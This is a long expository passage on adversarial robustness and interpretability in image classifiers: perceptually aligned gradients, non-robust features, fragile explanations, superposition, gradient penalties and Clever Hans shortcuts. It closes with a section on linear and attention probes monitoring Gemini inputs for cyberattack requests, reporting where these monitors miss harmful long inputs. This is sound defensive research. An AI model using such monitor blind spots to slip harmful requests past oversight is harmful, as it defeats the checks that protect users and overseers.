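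The experiment on names by Yurochkin and colleagues comes closest to testing generic robust training on groups of people. As well as SenSR, they tried a similar min-max method with ordinary Euclidean distance. This reduced the race gap from 7.01 to 3.88, while SenSR reduced it to 0.30. The generic method helped, perhaps because some of the changes it guarded against happened to point from one group of names towards the other. Euclidean distance does not ensure this, and on CIFAR10 generic adversarial training left the hardest class further behind. Adversarial training is therefore useful for fairness when the distance encodes the protected attributes. With a generic distance, the gaps between groups may narrow or widen, so a developer has to measure them.

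## Are robust models easier to interpret?

Adversarial training defends a model against attackers, but it also changes how easily people can see what the model responds to. Both effects involve the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. An attacker uses this gradient to decide whether to increase or decrease each pixel's value. Displaying the same gradient as an image is one of the simplest attribution methods, because it shows where a small change to a pixel would affect the loss most.

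Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, compared pictures of the gradients for networks with ordinary and adversarial training. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise, while those of the adversarially trained networks followed the edges and other visible features of the object. The researchers had only clipped and rescaled the values for display. They also followed the gradients to change photographs much more than the training attacks had, in some cases by a distance of up to 40, compared with 1 in training. The ordinary network's gradients produced a noisy version of the original, while the robust network's often produced what looked like a picture of another class.

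The effect isn't limited to adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, also found it in networks made robust by randomized smoothing, which averages a model's predictions over many noisy copies of the input. The effect is now usually called "perceptually aligned gradients", their term for it.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

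Tsipras and colleagues used an artificial task to explain why robust and ordinary models rely on different features. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and each input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1)$$

Suppose $p=0.95$, $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. The strong feature matches only 95% of the time, so a classifier trained for accuracy will rely on the average.

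An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move the mean of the weak features from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, and their average then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The same change can't reverse the strong feature, which is always 1 or −1. Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier escapes this problem. If its accuracy on unaltered inputs is at least $1-\delta$, and the attacker can change each feature by $2\eta$ or more, then

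$$\text{accuracy under attack}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p=0.95$, the bound is $19\delta$. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without an attack.

The 19% can be worked out from 100 typical inputs. The strong feature is wrong for 5 of them, so a classifier that makes only one mistake in total can follow the strong feature on at most one of those 5. The attack makes the weak features contradict the strong one on the other 95 inputs too. These then look just like the original 5, so the classifier still follows the strong feature at most a fifth of the time. Since the strong feature is right for all 95, the classifier gets at most 19 of them right. For the original 5, the attack leaves every kind of feature pointing to the wrong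 label.

The gradient of a linear classifier's score is its list of weights. Ordinary training spreads those weights over the 10,000 weak features, none of which means much alone, so a picture of the gradient would look like noise. Tsipras and colleagues prove that adversarial training sets all the weak features' weights to zero, so the picture would show a single bright spot. They found a similar pattern in linear classifiers trained to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training left weight only on pixels with stronger correlations.

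The example doesn't prove that robustness always reduces accuracy, because a classifier could be perfect on both measures if the strong feature were always right. But in experiments on CIFAR10, accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 92.2% to 79.6% when the training attacks could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. A model with clearer gradients is therefore usually a different, less accurate model, and its gradients don't explain the more accurate one.

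### Learning from images with the wrong labels

The weak features in the artificial task predict the label by construction. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, set out to show that real photographs contain features like these. They define a feature $f$ as any function that assigns a number to an image, scaled to average zero. For two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$, a feature is useful if it is correlated with the label, and robust if it remains so when an attacker makes the worst change in the permitted set $\Delta$:

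$$\mathbb E\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0,\qquad\qquad \mathbb E\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

A useful but non-robust feature helps predict the label, but small adversarial changes to the input can make it misleading. Ordinary training does not penalize a model for using such a feature, because the loss depends only on how well the feature predicts the label.

To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each training photograph so that an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen target class, then relabelled it as that class. For example, they might change a photograph of a dog imperceptibly until the network classified it as a cat, then label it "cat". Nearly all the new labels look wrong to a person. The researchers then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. The table gives its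 test accuracy in per cent. Restricted ImageNet is a set of larger photographs grouped into a few broad classes, such as dogs, birds and turtles.

| Training images | CIFAR10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, with random target labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, with target labels set by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR10. With random target labels, only the pattern that the attack had added reliably linked the images to their labels, so that pattern must contain information that also helps to classify real photographs. The last row is the most surprising because the labels there followed a fixed rule. Every dog might be labelled "cat" and every cat "ship", so the visible animals predicted the training labels too. A network that relied on them alone would call real dogs cats and get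 almost every test photograph wrong. The new network was still right more than four times as often as guessing, so it must have learned from the added patterns as well.

Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set meant to keep only the features a robust network uses. For each training photograph, they altered an unrelated photograph until a robust network's last hidden layer responded to both in nearly the same way, then gave the altered photograph the training photograph's label. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way had good accuracy and considerable resistance to attack. When they matched the responses of an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no resistance. A developer can therefore make a model more robust by removing features from the data, although here an adversarially trained network had to identify them first.

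Later work disputes how much of the problem these features explain. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are as useful as natural image features, arguing that if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already accepted that the second kind exists. Their relabelling experiment shows that attacks can use predictive features, but not that all attacks do.

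A noisy gradient may therefore be a correct description of a model that relies on patterns people can't see. If so, an explanation method that smooths the gradient until it looks sensible would hide features that the model uses. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model while the model depends on such features, so a developer who wants both has to change how the model is trained.

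They also calculated how adversarial training changes the gradient when two classes follow bell curves. Suppose the class means are $(1,\,0.1)$ and $(-1,\,-0.1)$, and the two features have variances of 1 and 0.01. The best linear classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, which gives 1 and 10. Its gradient points almost entirely along the second feature, even though the class means are ten times as far apart on the first. Adversarial training has the same effect as increasing both variances, and the smaller one grows by a much larger factor. With $\lambda=4$ in their formula, the variances become about 1.46 and 0.31, and the weights 0.69 and 0.33. The angle between the gradient and the line joining the two means falls from 79 to 20 degrees. Following the gradient then moves an input towards typical members of the other class, as Tsipras and colleagues had seen with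 photographs.

### Turning activations back into pictures

The gradient describes only how a network's output responds to its input. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, looked inside the network, at the activations of its last hidden layer, which they call its representation $R(x)$. They started with one photograph, $x_1$, and altered it until its representation matched that of another, $x_2$:

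$$\min_{\delta}\;\big\|R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\big\|_2$$

With an ordinary network, the altered photograph usually still looked like $x_1$. Two pictures can therefore look completely different to a person but have nearly identical representations in the network's last layer. With an adversarially trained network, the altered photograph resembled $x_2$. The same happened with pictures of things outside the training classes, and even with random patterns. Matching the representation closely required changing the pixels far more than the attacks in training had, so the result was not just a direct consequence of resisting small changes.

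Engstrom and colleagues also searched for inputs that maximised a single number in the representation. For robust networks, the search added recognisable details, such as stripes or red limbs, and maximising the same number added the same kind of detail to different starting images. For ordinary networks, the results were mostly meaningless to people. Researchers usually deal with this by adding constraints that favour natural-looking pictures, but then it is hard to tell which parts of a picture come from the network and which from the constraints. Robust networks don't need these constraints.

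Engstrom et al. and Tsipras et al. both attribute these benefits to the attacks used in training, which make changes that people ignore. A network trained to ignore the same changes has more in common with human vision. This explanation, like the fairness benefits of adversarial training, depends on which changes the attacks are allowed to make. It is plausible for pixels, but it is not obvious that a loan officer would or should ignore a small change to every number in a loan application. These results are therefore little evidence that a robust credit model would be easier to explain.

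### When a clear picture is also correct

A gradient that resembles an object may still describe the model incorrectly, since a person can judge the resemblance without knowing anything about the network. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, point to earlier studies in which several popular attribution methods gave nearly the same pictures after researchers randomized the model or its training labels. Those pictures looked better than plain gradients but could hardly have described what the model had learned.

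Shah and colleagues tested whether the pixels with the largest gradients are really the ones that matter most. They ranked the pixels of every image by gradient size, then made one set of images that kept only the top $k$ per cent and another that kept only the bottom $k$ per cent, with everything else blank. They trained a new network on each set and calculated

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k)=\text{accuracy with the top } k\%\;-\;\text{accuracy with the bottom } k\%$$

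The new networks are necessary because the original one was never trained on mostly blank pictures and might fail on them for that reason alone. A positive score means that the gradients identified informative pixels, and random rankings score zero on average.

Among ordinary networks, a small one trained on photographs of house numbers had positive scores, but for one trained on pictures of clothing, ranking pixels by gradient did no better than ranking them at random. Larger networks trained on CIFAR10 and on ten broad ImageNet classes had negative scores whenever $k$ was below 40%, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more informative than those with the largest. Adversarially trained networks had positive scores on all four datasets, and the scores rose with the size of the changes used in training.

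One weakness of this test is that a new network might use the remaining pixels differently from the original. Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset for which they knew the correct explanation. Each image has two blocks stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same for both labels. Both ordinary and robust networks classified 99.99% of the test images correctly, and their predictions almost never changed when Shah and colleagues blanked out the square, so the networks were clearly using the digit. Yet the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted both blocks, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

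Shah and colleagues propose "feature leakage" as the explanation, in which the gradient for one image also highlights places where the useful feature appears in other images. When they put the digit in the top block of every image, the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. They also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified version of the task, for a very wide network with one hidden layer. If the informative block can appear in any of five positions, such a network's gradient can be equally large at all five, whichever one holds the information in a given image. This makes sense because a gradient measures the effect of changing a pixel, and drawing part of a digit in the square's block could well affect the answer, even though nothing there affected it before.

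In BlockMNIST, ordinary and robust networks relied on the same block, but the gradient reliably identified that block only in the robust ones. So a gradient can be noisy and misleading even when the model uses the right feature. Ilyas and colleagues' account might instead suggest that noisy gradients mean the model uses features people can't see. Shah and colleagues tested only plain gradients in depth and left open how adversarial training prevents leakage.

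### Too little robustness and too much

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers a geometric explanation. Natural images are a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of pixels, and can be pictured as a curved surface, or manifold, in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. Some small changes to a photograph, such as slightly altering the shape of a dog's ear, move it along the surface. Most random changes move it off the surface and look like static.

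A very small change $u$ alters the model's output by approximately $\nabla f\cdot u$, so if changes that leave the surface have no effect, the gradient has no component pointing off it. Srinivas and colleagues prove that, as random noise becomes very small, the share of its effect that comes from directions off the surface equals the off-surface share of the gradient's squared length. For a gradient with a component of length 4 along the surface and one of length 3 off it, both shares are $9/25$, or 36%. A gradient with a low off-surface share consists mostly of the kinds of changes that distinguish one natural image from another, so it looks meaningful.

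Adversarial training doesn't distinguish between these directions, but Srinivas and colleagues argue that it affects them differently. A model has to respond to some changes along the surface to tell a dog from a cat. It gains nothing from responding to static, so training can remove that response without making the model less accurate. They admit they have no rigorous proof of this step for deep networks.

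Their experiments agree with the argument. They trained networks on CIFAR10 with three robustness methods, each at many strengths. A second network estimated the surface, and a diffusion model, a type of image generator, supplied gradients for comparison. As the strength increased, the networks at first became less sensitive only to changes off the surface, and their gradients became more similar to the diffusion model's. Beyond a certain strength, they also became less sensitive to changes along the surface, after which accuracy fell steeply and the gradients became less meaningful again. The most robust model is therefore not the easiest to interpret. The measure of alignment is also limited, because the diffusion model's gradients only stand in for those of an ideal classifier, which nobody has.

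The theory also implies that a model with clear gradients can still rely on the wrong features. Srinivas and colleagues divide an image into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which does not, and they show that an ideal classifier's gradients lie entirely in the signal. But if the sea appears behind most turtles in the data, the sea is part of the signal. It is also a large feature that survives small changes to every pixel, so adversarial training doesn't penalize the turtle classifier for relying on it. A robust classifier's gradients might only show more clearly that it relies on the sea. That would be useful to a developer, but the classifier would still fail on a turtle on the beach.

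### Training the gradients directly

Since robust training makes gradients meaningful, meaningful gradients might also make a model robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this by training networks to have such gradients without showing them any attacked images. They added a second term to the usual loss:

$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\sum_{t}\Big[1-\cos\!\big(\nabla_x f_t(x),\;g(x,t)\big)\Big]$$

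Here $f_t(x)$ is the network's score for class $t$, and $g(x,t)$ is a direction in which a person would expect the image to change to look more like that class. The added term depends only on the gradient's direction and is zero when that direction matches $g(x,t)$ exactly. This matters because other researchers had suggested that merely making gradients smaller improves robustness.

Nobody knows the true value of $g$, so Ganz and colleagues tried several approximations. The simplest pointed from the image towards a typical member of the target class, such as the average of that class's training photographs. The most principled came from a diffusion model. The resulting networks were much more robust than ordinarily trained ones, and Ganz and colleagues describe their robustness as comparable to that of adversarially trained networks. The method did better than adversarial training when there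 was little data, and when training vision transformers (a newer type of image network) from scratch. Adding the same term to two existing forms of adversarial training improved robustness by up to 5.25%.

This is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation across existing models, because Ganz and colleagues changed the gradients and then measured robustness. But the diffusion model's gradients also contain information about what natural images look like, which could improve robustness in other ways. The experiment also did not test whether a person could make a model more robust by using an explanation to edit it, which is a different use of interpretability.

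### The same answer with a different explanation

So far, robustness has meant that a model's answer stays the same. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 380 papers, treats the robustness of explanations as a separate line of research. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) showed that tiny changes to a photograph can leave the predicted label the same but produce a very different explanation. The attack worked on plain gradients and on two more elaborate attribution methods, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Methods that explain a prediction by pointing to influential training examples were also vulnerable. An ordinary robustness test would miss these changes in explanation because it checks only whether the label changes.

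Ghorbani and colleagues trace the problem to the curvature of the function that the model computes. After a small change $\delta$ to the input, the gradient is approximately

$$\nabla f(x+\delta)\;\approx\;\nabla f(x)+H\,\delta$$

where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how quickly the gradient itself changes. For a linear model, $H$ is zero and the gradient is the same everywhere. For a sharply curved function, even a small $\delta$ can produce a large change in the gradient.

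*Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) reproduces a picture in which an ordinary attack pushes an image across the decision boundary, while an attack on the explanation moves it along the boundary's contour and stays on the same side. Suppose a model has two input features and its output is constant along a circle. Moving an input along the circle doesn't change the output, but it turns the gradient, which always points straight out from the centre. On a circle of radius 10, a move of 0.1 turns the gradient by only 0.6 degrees. On a circle of radius 0.1, the same move turns it by 57 degrees. A gradient that had pointed entirely along the first feature would then have components of 0.54 and 0.84, and an attribution method would name the second feature as the more important.

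Large images make this easier because tiny changes to many pixels add up to a large distance. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If each number ranges from 0 to 1 and changes by 0.01, which is hard to see, the photograph moves a distance of almost 4.

A fragile explanation may still be faithful. In the circle example, the gradient correctly describes the model at both points, but the model's local behaviour differs between them. Even so, a doctor who receives different explanations for two scans that look identical can't use either to check the diagnosis, and someone who controls the model could exploit the same weakness to hide discrimination. Some researchers have suggested that adversarial training also makes explanations more stable. Stable predictions alone don't guarantee this, since the explanation changes along the small circle even though the prediction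 stays the same.

### More features than dimensions

The results so far concern how robust models respond to their inputs. Superposition is a possible link between robustness and the way a network stores information internally. A network is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving them directions that partly overlap. For example, a layer with two dimensions can store three features as arrows 120 degrees apart. If their values are $a$, $b$ and $c$, then reading off the first one gives

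$$a-\tfrac12 b-\tfrac12 c$$

The last two terms are interference from the other features. They do no harm as long as only one feature is active at a time, so a network can save space this way when its features are sparse, meaning rarely active. But single neurons then respond to several unrelated things, which makes the network harder to interpret. This is one reason researchers use sparse autoencoders to separate the features.

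An attacker can also exploit interference. Suppose 1,000 other features each overlap with the first feature by 0.05. An attacker who changes each of them by 0.01, in its most harmful direction, changes the reading of the first feature by 0.5. Many tiny effects add up, as in the 2014 linear account of adversarial examples, but here they come from how the network packs its features together.

Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested this in very small networks trained on artificial data. As they made the features sparser, the networks stored more features per dimension, and their vulnerability to attack rose along a closely matching curve, to more than three times its starting level. Because they controlled the sparsity, this is experimental evidence, although changing the sparsity also changes the data. They hesitated to apply the result to real networks because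 adversarial examples have other good explanations that don't involve superposition.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be a major or even the main cause of adversarial examples. They tested the link in both directions in toy models, where changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image network, they report only the second result.

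In the toy models, there is causal evidence that superposition affects robustness. For ResNet18, the evidence is only that adversarial training affects superposition, which could be a side effect rather than a cause of robustness. Adversarial training also changes other things about a network, including which features it uses, and any of those changes could be what makes it robust. Superposition is also harder to measure in a trained image network, because researchers have to estimate what the features are instead of choosing them as they do in a toy model.

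*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues for the same mechanism using toy models and public datasets. This mechanism is compatible with Ilyas and colleagues' account, because a network could both use features that people can't see and store them so that they interfere. But interference alone would have to explain the relabelling experiment, in which a network learned to classify real photographs from patterns made to fool another network. That might happen if networks trained on similar data store their features in similar ways. Elhage and colleagues cautiously suggest that superposition could explain why attacks on one network also work on others.

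If superposition is a main cause of vulnerability in large networks, reducing it should make a model both harder to attack and easier to interpret, because the two problems would share a cause. To test this, researchers would need to reduce superposition in a full-sized network without adversarial training, keep its accuracy about the same, and then attack it.

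## Can interpretability make a model more robust?

Ganz and colleagues made networks more robust by training them to have meaningful gradients, but their method would work even if nobody looked at those gradients. Interpretability could also make a model more robust by helping a developer see from an explanation that it relies on the wrong feature and correct the model.

This works only if three conditions hold. Suppose an attribution method highlights the sea in the turtle photographs. First, the explanation has to be faithful, meaning that the classifier does use the sea. Second, someone has to recognise that it shouldn't. Third, the correction has to stop the classifier from using the sea without pushing it towards another bad cue, such as a photographer's watermark.

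### Penalising the wrong reasons

One approach builds the correction into training. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used a mask $A$ to mark the parts of each input that the model should ignore. $A_{nd}$ is 1 if feature $d$ of example $n$ should be irrelevant and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

$$\sum_n \ell(\hat y_n,y_n)\;+\;\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2\;+\;\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

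where $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $k$. The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is large when a small change to a masked feature would alter the model's output, and the third discourages large parameters, which limits overfitting. The method doesn't require large gradients on the relevant features, because nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

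To test it, Ross and colleagues added a small grey square to a corner of each image in a set of handwritten digits. In the training images, the shade of the square depended on the digit, but in the test images it was random. An ordinary network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly, but 55% of the test images. When they masked the squares, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as for a network trained and tested on digits without squares.

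The developer still has to choose $\lambda_1$, and can't do so by maximising accuracy on held-back training data, because those images contain the same squares and a network that uses the squares would score best. Ross and colleagues recommend making the first two terms roughly equal in size.

The mask's usefulness also depends on the accuracy of the explanation used to choose it. In another experiment, Ross and colleagues joined measurements of flowers to measurements of tumours, so that either could predict the label. Removing the flower measurements from the test data reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 92% to 81%, so the network clearly used them. Gradients revealed this, but LIME identified only one important feature, which came from the tumour data, so a developer who relied on LIME would have had no reason to mask the flower measurements.

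Penalising one rule can make a model adopt another. Ross and colleagues showed this with tiny coloured images that a network could classify either by their corners or by three pixels in the top row. Ordinary training always led to the corner rule, but masking the corners led to the top-row rule. Both rules were valid, so the switch did no harm. But if someone masks the sea in the turtle photographs, the classifier may well switch to the watermark, which the mask does not cover.

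Ross and colleagues also proposed a version that needs no masks at the start. It trains one network, masks the features with the largest gradients, trains a second network, and so on. An expert chooses among the resulting networks. On the digits with grey squares, the second network avoided the squares, but by the last round the networks were using them again in some cases. The expert therefore still has to recognise which network is right for good reasons.

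A small gradient doesn't guarantee that the model ignores a feature, because it describes only the effect of very small changes. The training squares had just ten shades, 25 brightness levels apart. A network could keep its output flat around each shade, where the penalty applies, and still change its answer between shades. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, argue that explanation penalties work only with strong smoothing of the model, which lowers performance. They instead use the human explanation to define a set of changes to the input, and train the model to withstand them. This worked better than the earlier penalties, and combining the two worked best. Here a method from robustness research improved one from interpretability research, which is the reverse of the original idea.

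### Penalising the whole gradient

If the mask covers every feature, the penalty no longer says anything about right and wrong reasons. It simply makes the model less sensitive to its input. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested a penalty of this kind as a defence against adversarial examples, by minimising

$$L(x)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_2^2$$

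To see why this might help, suppose an attacker can move the input by a distance of at most $\epsilon$. For small $\epsilon$, the attacker can raise the loss by about $\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_2$. If the gradient has length 5 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the loss can rise by about 0.5, and halving the gradient's length halves that increase. But this estimate ignores curvature, so the loss could still rise steeply a little further from the original input.

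Ross and Doshi-Velez compared the penalty with other defences on three image datasets of digits and letters. Networks trained with the penalty resisted images altered to fool other networks, and when the changes were larger they generally did better than adversarially trained networks. They were much less successful against attacks that used their own gradients. Combining the penalty with adversarial training gave the best protection overall.

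The experiments also showed that a weak attack can make a defence look more effective than it is. One rival method, defensive distillation, trains a network on the softened outputs of another. On two of the datasets, the distilled networks appeared robust because their gradients were so close to zero that a simple attack left the images unchanged. However, images made to fool a different network also fooled the distilled ones.

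Researchers later expected much stronger tests. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) cites warnings by Carlini and Wagner and by Athalye and colleagues against judging defences by weak attacks. It still found the gradient penalty competitive with adversarial training, at a fraction of the training time. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) used AutoAttack, the standard benchmark for robustness on ImageNet photographs. When each pixel could change by up to 4 brightness levels out of 255, a modern network trained with the penalty was right 51.58% of the time, compared with 56.12% for the best adversarial training. Training with the penalty took 60% as much computation as one common form of adversarial training.

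The gradient penalty is therefore a real defence, but the stronger tests don't support Ross and Doshi-Velez's claim that it works as well as adversarial training or better. Their evidence on interpretability was also weak. The penalised networks' gradients looked smoother, and in a pilot study 11 people judged these networks' mistakes on altered images more reasonable than an ordinary network's, but the differences could have been due to chance (p-values of 0.07 and 0.08). Ross and Doshi-Velez suspected that progress on either robustness or interpretability would probably be progress on both. Srinivas and colleagues later found that gradients become less meaningful again in very robust networks, which suggests that this holds only up to a point.

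### A horse classifier that read the caption

Most developers start with a finished model and don't know what is wrong with it. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used explanations to look for faults in such models. Clever Hans, the horse in the title, took cues from his questioners' facial expressions, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024).

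Lapuschkin and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation to two classifiers trained on photographs from the same collection of 9,963. This attribution method passes a model's score for a class back through its layers, dividing the whole score among the pixels. Both classifiers did well on the test set. For pictures of horses, the most relevant pixels for one, a neural network, were on the horse and rider. The other, an older type of classifier based on Fisher vectors, relied mostly on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source.

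The researchers then tested this explanation by changing the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's evidence for a horse but hardly affected the neural network. Adding the tag to a picture of a Ferrari made the older classifier call the car a horse. These edits provide much better evidence than the highlighted corner alone, because they show directly that the tag changes the answer.

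Nobody can inspect thousands of attribution maps by hand, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also built SpRAy, a method that groups similar maps. It found four strategies for recognising horses: one used the horse and rider, one used hurdles and other riding equipment, and two used the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. SpRAy also uncovered a fault in the neural network that the researchers had missed when examining its maps by hand. They had padded the edges of the photographs to make them square. In pictures of aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it to recognise aeroplanes.

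### Faults that spread to other models

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to models trained without labels for a particular task. Developers often build many classifiers on top of one such model, and all of them can inherit its faults. The journal version is *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025).

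One example is a COVID-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and their captions. It was 88.6% accurate when both classes counted equally. But all of its false alarms came from one of the two sources of X-rays, where it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the negative cases (10 of only 25 images). To find the cause, Kauffmann and colleagues used a version of relevance propagation that explains why a model treats two images as similar. They found that PubMedCLIP matched X-rays of COVID-19 patients partly by the text printed on the images.

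The researchers found a similar fault in CLIP, a general model of images and text, and corrected it. A classifier built on CLIP to tell types of truck apart relied partly on a logo that appears in some pictures of garbage trucks. When they added the logo to every picture, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. They then removed the parts of an early layer that responded most strongly to text. Accuracy rose to 85.0% on the pictures with logos and was 85.2% on the originals.

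The other repair was to a system that looks for manufacturing defects by comparing each new photograph with pictures of sound products. The explanations showed that it relied partly on very fine detail in the background. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths out such detail, the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%. Its F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. Blurring every image before the comparison removed the fine detail and raised the score to 0.93.

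These repairs are the clearest evidence that explanations can make a model more robust, because Kauffmann and colleagues identified a cue, removed it, and measured performance under a shift before and after. In both cases they also checked that performance on the original task had not dropped. But they knew which shift to test, and they didn't compare their repairs with ones chosen without explanations. An engineer might also have thought of blurring the images without seeing an attribution map. Removing CLIP's response to text would presumably harm any classifier that needs to read road signs, so whether text is a spurious cue depends on what developers build on top of the model.

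### Can explanations reveal a cue that nobody suspects?

Success stories don't show how often explanations fail, so Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted spurious cues themselves in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. In datasets of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, they added a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To check whether a model relied on the cue, they added it to images that the model had placed in other classes. They counted the model as faulty if this moved more than 85% of these images into the cue's class, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%.

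They tested six explanation methods. Four were attribution methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. The fifth, TCAV, measures how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept, such as stripes. The sixth ranks training examples by their influence on a prediction.

When the researchers knew the cue and examined images that contained it, the attribution methods usually highlighted the tag or the stripes. The blurred background was much harder to detect. An attribution map can show that the background matters, but not that the blur is the reason. The methods also highlighted the tag for models that didn't use it. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that none of the methods reliably revealed that a model was faulty when the images lacked the cue.

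They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants received a warning about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
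|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Of the explanations, only TCAV led participants to reject the faulty model, and only when they had received a warning. Among participants who had no warning, the explanations lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3, so they may have raised some doubt. However, participants who received the warning but saw no explanation rated the faulty model higher than the normal one, which is a reason not to read much into a one-point difference.

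*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a different way to measure how well explanations reveal unknown cues and argues that some explanation methods may be effective.

Lapuschkin and colleagues' discoveries are also compatible with Adebayo and colleagues' results. The source tag and the blue padding surprised the people who found them, but both were visible in the images they examined, and finding the padding required comparing maps across the whole dataset. Adebayo and colleagues' participants, by contrast, judged a model from individual explanations. A developer who wants to find unknown faults should therefore examine many images at once, including unusual ones, and then test each suspicion by adding or removing the cue. This test is essential because attribution maps can give false alarms.

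### Probes on long inputs

Developers can also monitor a model's activations while it runs and act when they detect a problem. This leaves the model unchanged but can make the whole system more reliable. It works only if the detector is accurate on inputs unlike those it was trained on.

To train a linear probe, a researcher runs the model on labelled texts and records the activations $x_1,\dots,x_n$ at one layer, one list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). The probe calculates

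$$p=\sigma\!\Big(b+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$, to make $p$ high for texts with the property of interest and low for the rest. The developer then chooses a threshold above which the system reacts.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model. Probes need little extra compute because they use activations the model has already computed. The researchers trained most of them only on short inputs and on conversations with several turns, then tested them on inputs that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table gives error rates in per cent.

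| Probe | Harmful short inputs missed | Harmful long inputs missed | Harmful conversations missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 0.5 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 0.0 |
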